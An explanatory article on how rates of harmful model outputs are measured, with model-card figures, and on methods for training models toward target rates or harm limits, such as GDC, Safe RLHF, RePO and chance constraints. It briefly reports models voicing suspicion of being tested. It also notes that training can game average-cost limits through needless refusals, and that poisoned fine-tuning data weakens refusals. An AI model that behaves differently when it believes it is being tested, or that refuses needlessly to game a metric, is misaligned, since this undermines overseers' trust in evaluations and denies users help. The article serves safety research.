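The GPT-5.6 card gives two rates at which GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content, and one is about 75 times the other. On a set of difficult conversations, the model avoided such content 94.8% of the time, a failure rate of 5.2%. In simulated ordinary traffic, it failed in 0.07% of turns. OpenAI built the difficult set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, because those models had nearly perfect scores on its older tests. Both rates are for the model without the filters that OpenAI adds in its products.

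Selecting hard prompts raises the measured failure rate. For the GPT-5.2 jailbreak test, OpenAI removed every example that all its models had consistently handled safely. If a model always handles 900 of 1,000 prompts safely and fails on the other 100 a tenth of the time, removing the 900 raises its failure rate from 1% to 10%. The filtered test shows differences between models better, but its failure rate doesn't predict how often users will see failures.

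Hard test sets can also be small. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.8% on gore, down from 80.0% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI lists gore scores for seven models, and every score matches a whole number of successes out of 65, which suggests that the set contains only 65 conversations. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19 of them, or 29%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 42%. That interval includes GPT-5.5's failure rate of 20%.

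Anthropic publishes a harmless response rate, the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmless answer. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 98.76%, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, which means that harmful answers fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026, scored 97.84%, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of its system card. That was 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview gave harmful answers almost three times as often. Its lower score doesn't show that it was less safe than Opus 4.1, because Anthropic had since added a category for illegal and controlled substances.

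Results in later cards are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. thezvi sees noticeable slippage on some measures in the November results for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, though most rates remain very high. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, also from September, answers challenging requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results can't be used to rank the two companies, because each tests its models on its own prompts.

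Some published figures measure how often safeguards trigger. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. This is the rate of flagged sessions, and the rate of harmful ones may be far lower. Anthropic published the figure on launch day, so it presumably comes from trials before public release.

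Online platforms have measured unwanted content in real traffic for longer. YouTube's violative view rate is the share of views that go to videos which break its rules, so a prohibited video counts once for each view it receives. YouTube estimates the rate by having human reviewers judge a sample of videos. For the last quarter of 2020 it reported 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views, though this figure is too old to describe YouTube today. YouTube also warned that the rate may rise temporarily after it tightens a policy, because some previously acceptable videos become violations.

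| Figure | Rate | Detector | Share of | Describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, sexual content | 5.2% | Automatic grader | Difficult conversations | Hard test set |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, sexual content | 0.07% | Automatic labels | ChatGPT turns | Forecast of real traffic |
| *Section 8*: Claude Mythos Preview, harmful answers | 2.16% | Anthropic's grading | Harmful requests | Test set |
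| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5, safeguards triggered | Under 5% | Safety classifiers | Sessions | Product use, probably in trials |
| YouTube: views of prohibited videos, late 2020 | 0.16–0.18% | Human reviewers | Views | Real traffic |

A rate from a test set carries over to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Tests built from real conversations, like OpenAI's simulation, should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

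## Can a model be trained to produce a pattern at a chosen rate?

A developer may want to lower a model's flagged rate to a particular figure, say from 5% to 1%. Ordinary reward training scores each completion separately, so a penalty on flagged completions lowers their share without setting a target for it. In Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), which Khalifa and colleagues published in 2020, the developer first specifies the target share, then works out which model would have it. GDC and its successors have moved rates much closer to their targets, but they often fall short.

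### The closest model that meets the target

GDC describes a pattern by a feature φ(x), such as a detector's verdict, which is 1 if completion *x* has the pattern and 0 otherwise. A pointwise constraint fixes the average of φ at 1 (or at 0, to ban the pattern entirely), and a distributional constraint fixes it at a fraction, such as 0.01.

A model can meet the constraint and still be useless. A model that wrote the same harmless sentence 99 times in 100 and a swear word the rest of the time would have a flagged rate of exactly 1%. The GDC researchers got a similar result when they tried a rival method on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They wanted very positive text, and the method optimized only for the highest scores. All 10,000 samples were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism.

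GDC therefore looks for the distribution closest to the original model among all those that meet the constraint. Let *a(x)* be the probability of a text under the original model and *p(x)* its probability under the new one. KL divergence measures how far *p* has moved from *a*:

D(p, a) = the sum, over all completions x, of p(x) × ln(p(x) / a(x))

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as *p* puts more probability on texts that are improbable under *a*. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

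Lagrange multipliers give the minimum. Subtract λ times the average of φ and ν times the sum of the probabilities from D(p, a), and set the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero:

ln(p(x) / a(x)) + 1 − λφ(x) − ν = 0

The logarithm of p(x)/a(x) is therefore λφ(x) plus a constant, which means that

p(x) = a(x) × exp(λφ(x)) / Z

or, for short, p(x) ∝ a(x)·exp(λφ(x)). Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and λ takes whatever value meets the target.

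No other distribution does better. Take any distribution *c* that also meets the constraint. Since ln(p(x)/a(x)) equals λφ(x) − ln Z, its average depends only on the average of φ, which is the same under *c* as under *p*. It follows that

D(c, a) = D(c, p) + D(p, a)

D(c, p) is never negative and is zero only if *c* and *p* are the same, so *p* is the unique closest distribution. With several features, the exponent becomes a sum, λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) and so on. A hard ban is the limit as λ goes to minus infinity. The formula then gives zero probability to every text with the feature and scales up the probabilities of all the others by the same factor.

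### From 5% to 1%

For a single yes-or-no feature, exp(λ) is the ratio between the target odds and the original odds. To cut a flagged rate from 5% to 1%:

exp(λ) = (0.01 / 0.99) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.192, so λ ≈ −1.65

Z is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.192 ≈ 0.96. The probability of a flagged completion changes by a factor of 0.192 / 0.96 = 0.2, and that of any other completion by a factor of 1 / 0.96 ≈ 1.042. The KL cost is

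0.01 × ln(0.2) + 0.99 × ln(1.042) ≈ 0.025 nats

A hard ban costs ln(1 / 0.95) ≈ 0.051 nats. Other targets compare as follows:

| Target rate | λ | Each flagged completion becomes | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.95 | 2.5 times rarer | 0.012 |
| 1% | −1.65 | 5 times rarer | 0.025 |
| 0.1% | −3.96 | 50 times rarer | 0.046 |
| 0% | −∞ | impossible | 0.051 |

Reducing the rate from 5% to 1% produces about half the KL divergence from the original model that a complete ban does. Both divergences are small, with a complete ban coming to about 0.0002 nats per token over a 250-token completion. Staying close to the original model is therefore a weak reason to tolerate the last 1%. Better reasons depend on content, such as the presence of harmless text among the flags, and KL divergence does not measure content.

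Every flagged completion becomes exactly one-fifth as likely, regardless of severity, because φ is 1 for all of them. Suppose a million completions originally include 50,000 flagged ones, of which 49,950 contain swearing and 50 contain dangerous instructions. After the change, 9,990 contain swearing and 10 contain dangerous instructions, so the dangerous share of the flagged set is still one in a thousand. Harmful completions that the detector misses become 1.042 times as likely, as does all other unflagged text.

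A developer who wants to reduce the dangerous completions more sharply has to add information about them to the formula, for instance as a separate feature with a target of zero. GDC also accepts graded features, such as a classifier's score. With a graded feature, a negative λ lowers the probability of high-scoring texts the most, though limits on the average of a learned harm score have their own weaknesses.

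For a reduction like this one, training isn't necessary. A developer could keep every unflagged completion and a random 19% of the flagged ones, generating a new completion whenever one is discarded. This produces *p* exactly and discards about 4% of the drafts. A 1% target would be odd for dangerous instructions, though, because the developer would be randomly letting through some that the detector had caught. Raising a rate this way takes more computation. Going from 7.4% to 50% would take nearly seven drafts for each text kept. Training moves the extra computation to the start, and the finished model needs no detector while it runs.

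### Fitting λ and training the model

GDC has two algorithms, one to find λ and one to train a model. To find λ, the researchers drew 20,000 texts from the original model and gave each a weight of exp(λφ(x)). The weighted share of texts with the feature estimates the rate that a given λ would produce:

estimated rate = (the sum of exp(λφ(x)) × φ(x)) / (the sum of exp(λφ(x)))

If 1,000 of the 20,000 texts are flagged, the estimated rate is 1,000 × exp(λ) / (1,000 × exp(λ) + 19,000), which equals 1% when exp(λ) is 0.192. λ can be solved by hand for one feature, but for several overlapping features, the researchers adjusted all the λs in small steps until the estimated rates were close enough to the targets.

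This works only if the sample contains the feature. At an original rate of 0.01%, a sample of 20,000 texts contains two examples on average, and about one in seven such samples contains none.

Knowing λ is not enough to write text with. The formula gives relative probabilities for whole texts, whereas a language model has to choose one token at a time. The second algorithm therefore trains a new model, π, to imitate *p*. It needs a proposal model *q* to supply texts, and at the start *q* is the original model. Training repeats these steps:

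1. Draw a text *x* from *q*.
2. Compute its weight, a(x) × exp(λφ(x)) / q(x).
3. Adjust π to make *x* more probable, in proportion to the weight.
4. From time to time, estimate whether π is now closer to *p* than *q* is. If so, replace *q* with a copy of π.

In the 5%-to-1% example, a flagged text initially counts 0.19 times as much as an unflagged one, so flagged texts make up 1% of what π learns from. The replacement in step 4 helps most when the developer wants to make something rare more common. If one text in 10,000 contains the desired word, nearly all the early samples are useless, and training speeds up once *q* begins to produce the word more often. In the researchers' tests with single words, the replacement helped more when the word was rarer.

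Step 3 is an existing training rule called distributional policy gradient. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) also describes this rule as a way to learn a proposal.

### The GPT-2 experiments

Khalifa and colleagues tested distributional constraints on the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, after training it further on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it then wrote were about women, according to a rule that counted pronouns. The target was 50%. After training with GDC, the share was 36.7% according to the paper's table and 35.6% according to its text. (A difference of that size is well within chance for samples of 2,048 texts, which the researchers used for evaluation during training.)

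In a second experiment they set targets for four groups of professions at once:

| Profession | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Art | about 10% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business and politics | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The detectors were crude word lists that counted "student" as science and "queen" as business and politics. The sports result is the closest to the problem of lowering a flagged rate. It came near its 10% target but was slightly above it, so it would have failed if 10% had been a ceiling.

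Four further experiments combined a pointwise constraint, that every biography belong to a given profession, with a distributional one, that half be about women. The share in the required profession rose to 92.9% for sports, 88.6% for art, 82.4% for business and 74.7% for science. The professions' initial shares ranked in the same order, from 17.5% for sports down to 1.2% for science. The share of women ended between 28.8% and 37.7%.

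One likely reason for the misses is a loose stopping rule. The researchers stopped adjusting λ once the squared error fell below 0.01, which allows an error of ten percentage points, so a λ that produces 40% women would satisfy a target of 50%. If the search moved up from 7.4% in small steps, it probably stopped near 40%, and the trained model then missed the rate set by λ by only three or four points. The same tolerance would be useless for a cut from 5% to 1%, because the original model is already within ten points of the target and λ could stay at zero.

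The stopping rule can't explain why science ended about 20 points short, so the cause must lie at least partly in the second algorithm. The researchers studied this problem separately with the word "amazing". They generated a million texts with GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word, and trained the model on all but 500 of them in the ordinary way. These were true samples from the target distribution, with no weights or proposal models involved. Yet when the model best predicted the 500 held-out texts, only 56% of its own texts contained "amazing". Further training raised the share, but by then the model was memorising its examples. A small network apparently has difficulty ensuring that a whole text meets a condition while choosing tokens one by one. The rates in the pointwise experiments were also still rising when training ended.

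### Choosing a penalty or choosing a rate

Many developers train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which raises a reward learned from people's judgements while penalising KL divergence from the original model. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, shows that RLHF is a special case of matching a target distribution. Suppose each flagged completion loses one unit of reward and β is the weight on KL divergence. The best possible model is then

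p(x) ∝ a(x) × exp(−φ(x) / β)

This is GDC's formula with λ = −1/β. A β of about 0.61 lowers the flagged rate from 5% to 1%, but from 20% only to 4.6%. GDC lets the developer choose the rate and compute the penalty that produces it, instead of setting a penalty and observing the resulting rate.

Korbak also borrowed a technique from reinforcement learning to make GDC's training less noisy. All the weights in step 3 are positive, so each update makes the sampled text more probable, even if that text is already too common. Subtracting a baseline from the weights makes texts with low weights less probable instead.

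The original GDC trains a model that writes without a prompt. Korbak extended the approach to models that respond to an input and tested it on translation, summarisation and code generation. With prompts, a developer must decide whether a 1% target is an average across all prompts or a limit for each. Using the same λ for every prompt meets an average target with the smallest KL divergence from the original model, but it reduces the chance of a flagged answer by a smaller factor on riskier prompts. For example, a λ of −1.65 lowers that chance from 5% to 1% on one prompt, from 50% to 16% on another and from 90% to 63% on a third.

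### Newer methods

Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, start from the same problem as GDC and offer two ways to solve it. CGM-reward resembles GDC: it fits λ first and then trains towards the resulting distribution. CGM-relax never computes λ. It minimises a sum of two terms:

(actual rate − target rate)² + w × D(p, a)

The weight *w* sets how much closeness to the original model matters. The optimum always falls a little short of the target. In the 5%-to-1% example, the optimal rate is 1.6% if *w* is 0.01 and 1.08% if *w* is 0.001. A squared error computed from a small batch is too high on average because random variation between batches adds to it, so the researchers subtract an estimate of that variation.

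The researchers tested both methods on Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, which wrote short children's stories about characters with given professions. Only 18% of the lawyers in its stories were women. Asking in the prompt for male and female characters with equal probability helped, but left a large imbalance. The researchers then trained the model for gender parity in each profession separately. CGM-relax reduced the imbalance to less than a third of what Khalifa and colleagues' method left, but moved the model further from the original. CGM-reward did slightly better than Khalifa and colleagues' method at the same distance from the original. The distances were small, below 0.01 nats per token.

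Of the six professions left out of training, four became more balanced and two became less balanced. A developer who trains a flagged rate down on some kinds of prompts therefore has to measure it on other kinds too, because it may have gone up there.

Rare patterns are harder to control. In a simulation with a much simpler generative model, Smith and colleagues tried to halve the probability of an unwanted outcome, using batches of 100 samples. When the outcome's original probability was 1%, training removed 80% to 90% of the error. At 0.1% it removed about half, and below that the results got worse. Larger batches would probably help, but harmful answers can be very rare. At a rate of 0.01%, even a batch of 2,048 texts, the size used for GDC, has only about a one in five chance of containing one.

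Other researchers build the target rate into the reward. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards, so it can reward answers that are rarer in the group than the target calls for. *MaD-RL* (2026) uses this to train a model towards any stated split between categories while it also learns a task, and reports that matching the split somewhat reduces accuracy on the task. *Sample What You Say* (2026) points out that GAPO, an earlier method of this kind, mistakenly counts each answer as part of the group it is compared with.

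The flaw would be serious for a low flagged rate. In a group of 16, one flagged answer makes up 6.25%, so with a target of 1% every flagged answer looks too common, and training would push the rate towards zero. If the count covers only the other 15 answers, the measured rate for a flagged answer is usually zero and sometimes 6.7% or more. These measurements average out to the true rate, but the average is only reliable over a great many groups.

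Long training can also change the mix of texts within a category. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove that an ideal update with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor, as GDC's formula does. Real updates use a limited number of samples, which introduces errors. These errors average out to zero in any one step, but under certain conditions they reduce the variety of the model's answers on average, and this reduction accumulates over many steps. A model might then keep its flagged rate at 1% but repeat the same few flagged texts. This should affect GDC less than reinforcement learning, because GDC's target stays fixed during training instead of moving with the model.

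### Bringing clichés down to human frequency

Overused phrases are particularly well suited to a rate target because their rate in human writing can serve as the target. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared how often words and phrases appeared in human text and in 2,000 pieces that each of several models wrote from creative-writing prompts. In the stories by Google's gemma-3-12b, the sequence "heart hammered ribs" (with small words left out) was 1,192 times as common as in human writing. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common, but that comparison is biased against the model because the human figures for single words come from a general word list rather than from fiction alone. Sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were 6.3 times as common in some models' writing as in human writing.

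For a rare phrase, the λ that restores human frequency is roughly minus the logarithm of this ratio, or −7.1 for the hammering heart and −1.8 for "It's not X, it's Y". Paech and colleagues instead listed the most overused patterns and suppressed them in one of two ways.

The first is a sampler that watches the text as the model writes. When a listed phrase appears, the software goes back to the phrase's first token, divides that token's probability by 10 to the power of 10*s*, and draws again. The developer sets the strength *s* between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. With *s* at 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" drops to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times that of "Mural". The software excludes "Mural" as too unlikely, so "Tapestry" stays.

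At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of listed phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt asked for them. GDC's formula would make all texts containing a cliché rarer by the same factor, whether or not the writer needed the phrase. The sampler leaves a phrase in when there is no good alternative, as a student asking about a cliché would want. However, a developer can't set a target rate and can only choose a strength and count the phrases that remain. The sampler also slows generation, by 69% with 1,000 listed patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

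The second method trains the model itself to suppress the patterns. Each time the sampler goes back, it provides a training example consisting of a token to avoid, such as "Elara", and plausible replacements, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". Training makes the replacements more likely than the unwanted token and stops once they lead by a set margin, while a penalty keeps the values for other tokens close to the original. After training, Gemma-3-12b produced 92% fewer listed patterns with a list of 2,000, and 83% fewer with a list of 8,000. Its writing scores stayed within about one point of the original 67.8 out of 100, although the judge was another language model and the researchers want human raters to repeat the test. Without the margin, suppression reached 98% but the writing score fell to about 20. Llama-3.3-70B was more easily damaged, and a gentler version of the training removed only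 66% of the patterns on its list.

These percentages measure how much of the overuse is gone, not how close a phrase is to its human frequency. If every phrase became 90% rarer, "heart hammered ribs" would still be 119 times as common as in human writing, whereas "It's not X, it's Y" would fall to about 0.6 times the human rate. The sampler can remove "It's not X, it's Y" entirely, even though people use it.

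Matching human frequency would require a separate target for each phrase, which may be too many for current methods. In Smith and colleagues' simulations, CGM-relax removed most of the error with up to 1,000 targets at once, but it moved the model further from the original than necessary. CGM-reward, like GDC, has to fit a λ for every target, and it usually failed at that step with more than 30 targets.

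## Why can a limit on average harm leave harmful answers in place?

An average of yes-or-no harm labels is the rate of harmful answers, but many safety-training methods limit the average of a graded score, which is negative for safe answers and positive for harmful ones. Negative scores offset positive ones, so that average can stay within its limit even when half of the answers are harmful.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

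In ordinary RLHF, people compare answers and a single reward model learns their overall preferences. They must weigh helpfulness against harm when, for instance, one answer explains clearly how to become a serial killer and the other refuses. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and for harm. The crowdworkers also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned from the harm rankings and the safety labels.

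The labels give the cost a natural zero. Training fits the cost *C* so that

probability that the answer is unsafe = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

A cost of zero corresponds to 50%, a cost of 5 to 99.3%, and a cost of −10 to 0.005%. The first cost model classified test answers as safe or unsafe with 95.6% accuracy, and the models for the two later rounds of training were about 85% accurate.

Ideally, the trained model would be as helpful as possible without ever giving an answer with a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues considered this difficult to achieve with reinforcement learning, so they relaxed the ban to an expected-cost constraint:

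average cost + d ≤ 0

The developer can raise *d* to require a lower average. Training then minimises

−(average reward) + λ × (average cost + d)

The multiplier λ rises while average harm is above the limit, which gives harm more weight relative to helpfulness. Once average harm is below the limit, λ falls and training concentrates on helpfulness again. The researchers tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

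In its main experiment, Safe RLHF trained the open model Alpaca-7B in three rounds, adding new attack prompts before the second and third. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. But a model could satisfy the limit on average harm while giving harmful answers far more often than that.

### How safe answers offset unsafe ones

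Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. Converting each cost into a probability that the answer is unsafe before averaging would give about 50%, close to the true share of unsafe answers.

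More generally, suppose safe answers cost −*a*, unsafe ones cost *b*, and a share *s* of answers is unsafe. The average cost is s × b − (1 − s) × a, which is at most zero whenever

s ≤ a / (a + b)

With *a* at 10 and *b* at 5, two-thirds of the answers can be unsafe. A stricter limit helps, but not reliably. Requiring an average of at most −9 lowers the permitted share of unsafe answers to 6.7%. But training can raise that share again by making safe answers score even lower, perhaps through extra warnings or needless refusals. If safe answers score −20, the same limit permits 44% unsafe answers.

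Peng and colleagues found this problem in practice. They chose a set of training prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with an expected-cost constraint did not make the model safer, because it already met the constraint. In a supplement, they report runs on three sets of prompts in which about a third of the answers in each training batch were still unsafe near the end of training.

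### Penalising only positive cost

Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with its positive part, C⁺ = max(C, 0). The costs of −10 and +5 become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so the safe answer no longer offsets the unsafe one. The average of C⁺ can be zero only if no answer has a positive cost, which makes a limit of zero a ban again. RePO maximises

average reward − λ × (average of C⁺) − β × (KL divergence from the original model)

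At each step, the algorithm sorts a batch of answers by the sign of their cost. It trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for a mixture of helpfulness and lower cost. The multiplier λ grows in proportion to the average of C⁺ and never falls, so harm carries increasing weight as long as unsafe answers remain.

The proof that this amounts to a ban holds only if λ can grow without limit, but the researchers capped it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama-3.2-3B. A very helpful answer with a slightly positive cost can therefore still gain more from its helpfulness than it loses to the penalty.

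They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on both models:

| Model | Training | Average cost | Unsafe, by the cost model | Unsafe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

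After training with Safe RLHF, Llama-3.2-3B's answers had an average harm score well below zero, yet almost a quarter of them were unsafe. RePO left far fewer unsafe answers and slightly raised the average helpfulness score, which Safe RLHF had lowered.

The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from no longer letting safe answers offset harmful ones. RePO also reached a lower average cost, because it keeps reducing cost after the average has fallen below zero. A Safe RLHF run with a stricter limit would have been a fairer comparison. The cost model probably also overstates the safety of all the trained models, because it guided their training or, for one of the baselines, a closely related process. GPT-4o, which judged answers to largely different prompts, still rated 28% to 31% of RePO's answers unsafe.

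### Limiting how many examples get worse

Developers often train a finished model further on a new task, and this can weaken its refusals even if the new data is harmless. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, try to limit the damage with a chance constraint, which restricts the share of cases above a threshold. They start from a set of questions that each have a known safe answer and measure how much further training degrades each one:

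Δ = ln(probability of the safe answer before) − ln(probability of the safe answer after)

A Δ of 0.1 means that the safe answer has become about 10% less likely. A negative Δ means it has become more likely, so an average of Δ would again allow improvements on some questions to hide damage on others. The chance constraint is

share of examples with Δ > τ ≤ α

The share on the left is the violation rate. In the main experiments τ is 0.1 and α is 0.05, so at most 5% of the examples may degrade by more than 0.1.

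Gradient-based training can't work with this share directly. A small change to the model usually moves no example across the threshold, so the gradient is zero. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the yes-or-no count with a ramp:

max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0)

The ramp is never negative, and it is above 1 whenever Δ is above τ. Its average is therefore at least as large as the violation rate, so keeping that average at or below α also keeps the violation rate at or below α.

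At the main setting, β is 10 and the ramp takes a simpler form. Since βτ = 1, the expression 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1) is just 10Δ. The constraint becomes

average of 10 × max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.05, or average of max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.005

By Markov's inequality, the share of cases in which a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold is at most its average divided by that threshold. Here the bound is 0.005 / 0.1 = 5%, which equals α.

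So the method also limits an average, although the paper presents it as an alternative to controlling averages. Unlike an ordinary average limit, it ignores negative values, as RePO does, and its limit is low enough to imply a useful bound on how often values exceed τ. The paper correctly proves that a non-negative quantity can have a small average and still exceed τ in some share of cases, but Markov's inequality limits that share.

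The limit of 0.005 is stricter than the 5% chance constraint it replaces. If 1% of examples degraded by 1 each, they would satisfy the chance constraint, but the average degradation would be 0.01, twice the new limit. Across the 5,000 examples in the experiments, positive degradation can add up to at most 25, whereas the chance constraint would let 250 examples degrade without any limit. That whole total could still fall on one example, making its safe answer about 72 billion times less likely.

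### Correcting the training step

Let *g* be the average of the ramp minus α, so that *g* is at most zero when the model meets the constraint. Ordinary training moves the model's parameters in the direction −∇L, which reduces the loss on the new task fastest. Entesari and Fazlyab allow a direction *d* only if

∇g · d ≤ −κg

The left side is the rate at which *g* changes. If the ordinary direction satisfies the condition, training uses it unchanged. If not, the method makes the smallest correction that does:

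d = −∇L − λ∇g, where λ = (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / |∇g|²

The researchers set κ to 1 divided by the learning rate. To a first approximation, one step then changes *g* by at most −*g*. A model within the limit can move up to it but not past it, and a model over the limit has to return in a single step. Safe RLHF's multiplier instead builds up over many steps after a violation.

This holds only roughly, because each step estimates *g* from just ten safety examples. One example with a Δ of 0.1 puts the batch average at 0.01, twice the limit, even if the other nine have not degraded. Another batch may miss every degraded example. The researchers suggest adding a margin to allow for such errors. The correction also about doubles the time each training step takes.

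### A limit on getting worse

To test the method, Entesari and Fazlyab trained three open models on 5,000 safe question-and-answer pairs. They then trained each model on 1,000 examples of a new task, after replacing half of the examples with harmful questions and answers. The tasks were judging sentiment, sorting news by topic and solving school mathematics problems. Afterwards, the models answered 700 new harmful prompts, and a classifier flagged an answer if it gave any category of harm a probability above 0.4.

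The mathematics task shows the trade-off best. Each cell gives the flagged rate on the harmful prompts, followed by the share of mathematics problems that the model solved:

| Stage or defence | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% / 28.0% | 43.4% / 38.0% | 55.3% / 18.5% |
| After safety training | 35.0% / 17.0% | 54.6% / 25.0% | 78.6% / 17.5% |
| New task, no defence | 63.7% / 63.3% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 89.4% / 35.5% |
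| New task, SafeGrad | 49.5% / 54.2% | 61.3% / 31.7% | 82.4% / 35.8% |
| New task, SafeLoRA | 35.8% / 13.5% | 50.1% / 25.8% | 77.8% / 17.3% |
| New task, Entesari and Fazlyab | 36.0% / 26.7% | 54.8% / 32.5% | 79.4% / 26.8% |

SafeGrad and SafeLoRA are two of the seven rival defences in the comparison. SafeGrad removes the part of each training step that conflicts with safety. After training, SafeLoRA projects the changes to the model's weights onto directions associated with safety.

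The chance-constrained method kept the flagged rate close to its level after safety training, and the models still learned some mathematics. The method also limited the effect of heavy poisoning. When the harmful share of the sentiment data rose from 5% to 50%, Qwen-3.5-4B's flagged rate rose from 31.1% to 34.0% with the method and from 42.5% to 54.6% without a defence.

The claim that it consistently outperforms the other defences is too strong, though. On Qwen-3.5-9B, SafeLoRA had a lower flagged rate on all three tasks, with similar accuracy on sentiment and news. The method's accuracy advantage in mathematics was about seven points, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of nearly nine points across three runs. The method also failed to limit the worst cases on this model, where the classifier's harm probability at the 90th percentile was 0.78 after safety training and between 0.82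 and 0.86 after the new tasks.

The constraint limits only how much worse a model gets, so a model that starts out bad can stay bad. Safety training had raised the flagged rate for two of the three models, from 43% to 55% and from 55% to 79%, and the method preserved those high rates. Across all models and tasks, between 34% and 79% of the harmful prompts still got flagged answers under the method. These prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic, but 79% is still far above α = 5%.

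Changing α, the share of safety examples allowed to exceed the threshold, barely affected the flagged rate either. In a test on Qwen-3.5-4B, the flagged rate was 31.3% with α at 1% and 31.4% with α at 20%. The researchers take such results as a sign that the method is robust, but the results also mean that a developer can't set the rate of harmful answers by choosing α. The constraint concerns the probabilities the model assigns to 5,000 fixed safe answers, and these can stay high while the model gives harmful answers to other questions. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own answers instead, but leave that to future work.

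### Confidence in an average

A model may also appear to meet a constraint because the sample used to check it was unusually favourable. HC-RLHF, a method from Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adds a final test on prompts that played no part in training. From the costs of *m* new answers it computes an upper limit on the true average cost:

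upper limit = sample average + t × (sample standard deviation) / √m

The value *t* comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the confidence level. If the upper limit is at or below the permitted average, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. At 90% confidence, the chance of returning a model whose true average harm exceeds the permitted average is at most 10%.

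This guarantee does not prevent safety compensation. If a model's answers have harm scores of −10 and +5 equally often, the average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. With 4,000 test answers, the upper limit on the average is about −2.35. The model is therefore well within a limit of zero, even though the half of its answers that score +5 are unsafe.

Training under HC-RLHF is stricter than the test, because it requires the average cost plus *K* standard deviations to stay within the limit. *K* is deliberately large so that the model is likely to pass the test later. With a batch of 64 answers and 4,000 test prompts, the method's formula gives a *K* of about 0.69. The model in the example would break this constraint, since −2.5 + 0.69 × 7.5 is about 2.7. But if its safe answers had a cost of −30 instead of −10, it would satisfy both the training constraint and the test, even though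 half of its answers would still be unsafe.

It is also less clear what a cost of zero means than in Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels. Comparisons depend only on the difference between two costs, so adding 3 to every cost would fit the data equally well. The training therefore doesn't tie a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

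In 30 trials at 90% confidence, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit on average cost. If the trials were independent, 30 successes would be just enough for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, but they resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. In another experiment, with one run of each method at each of five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

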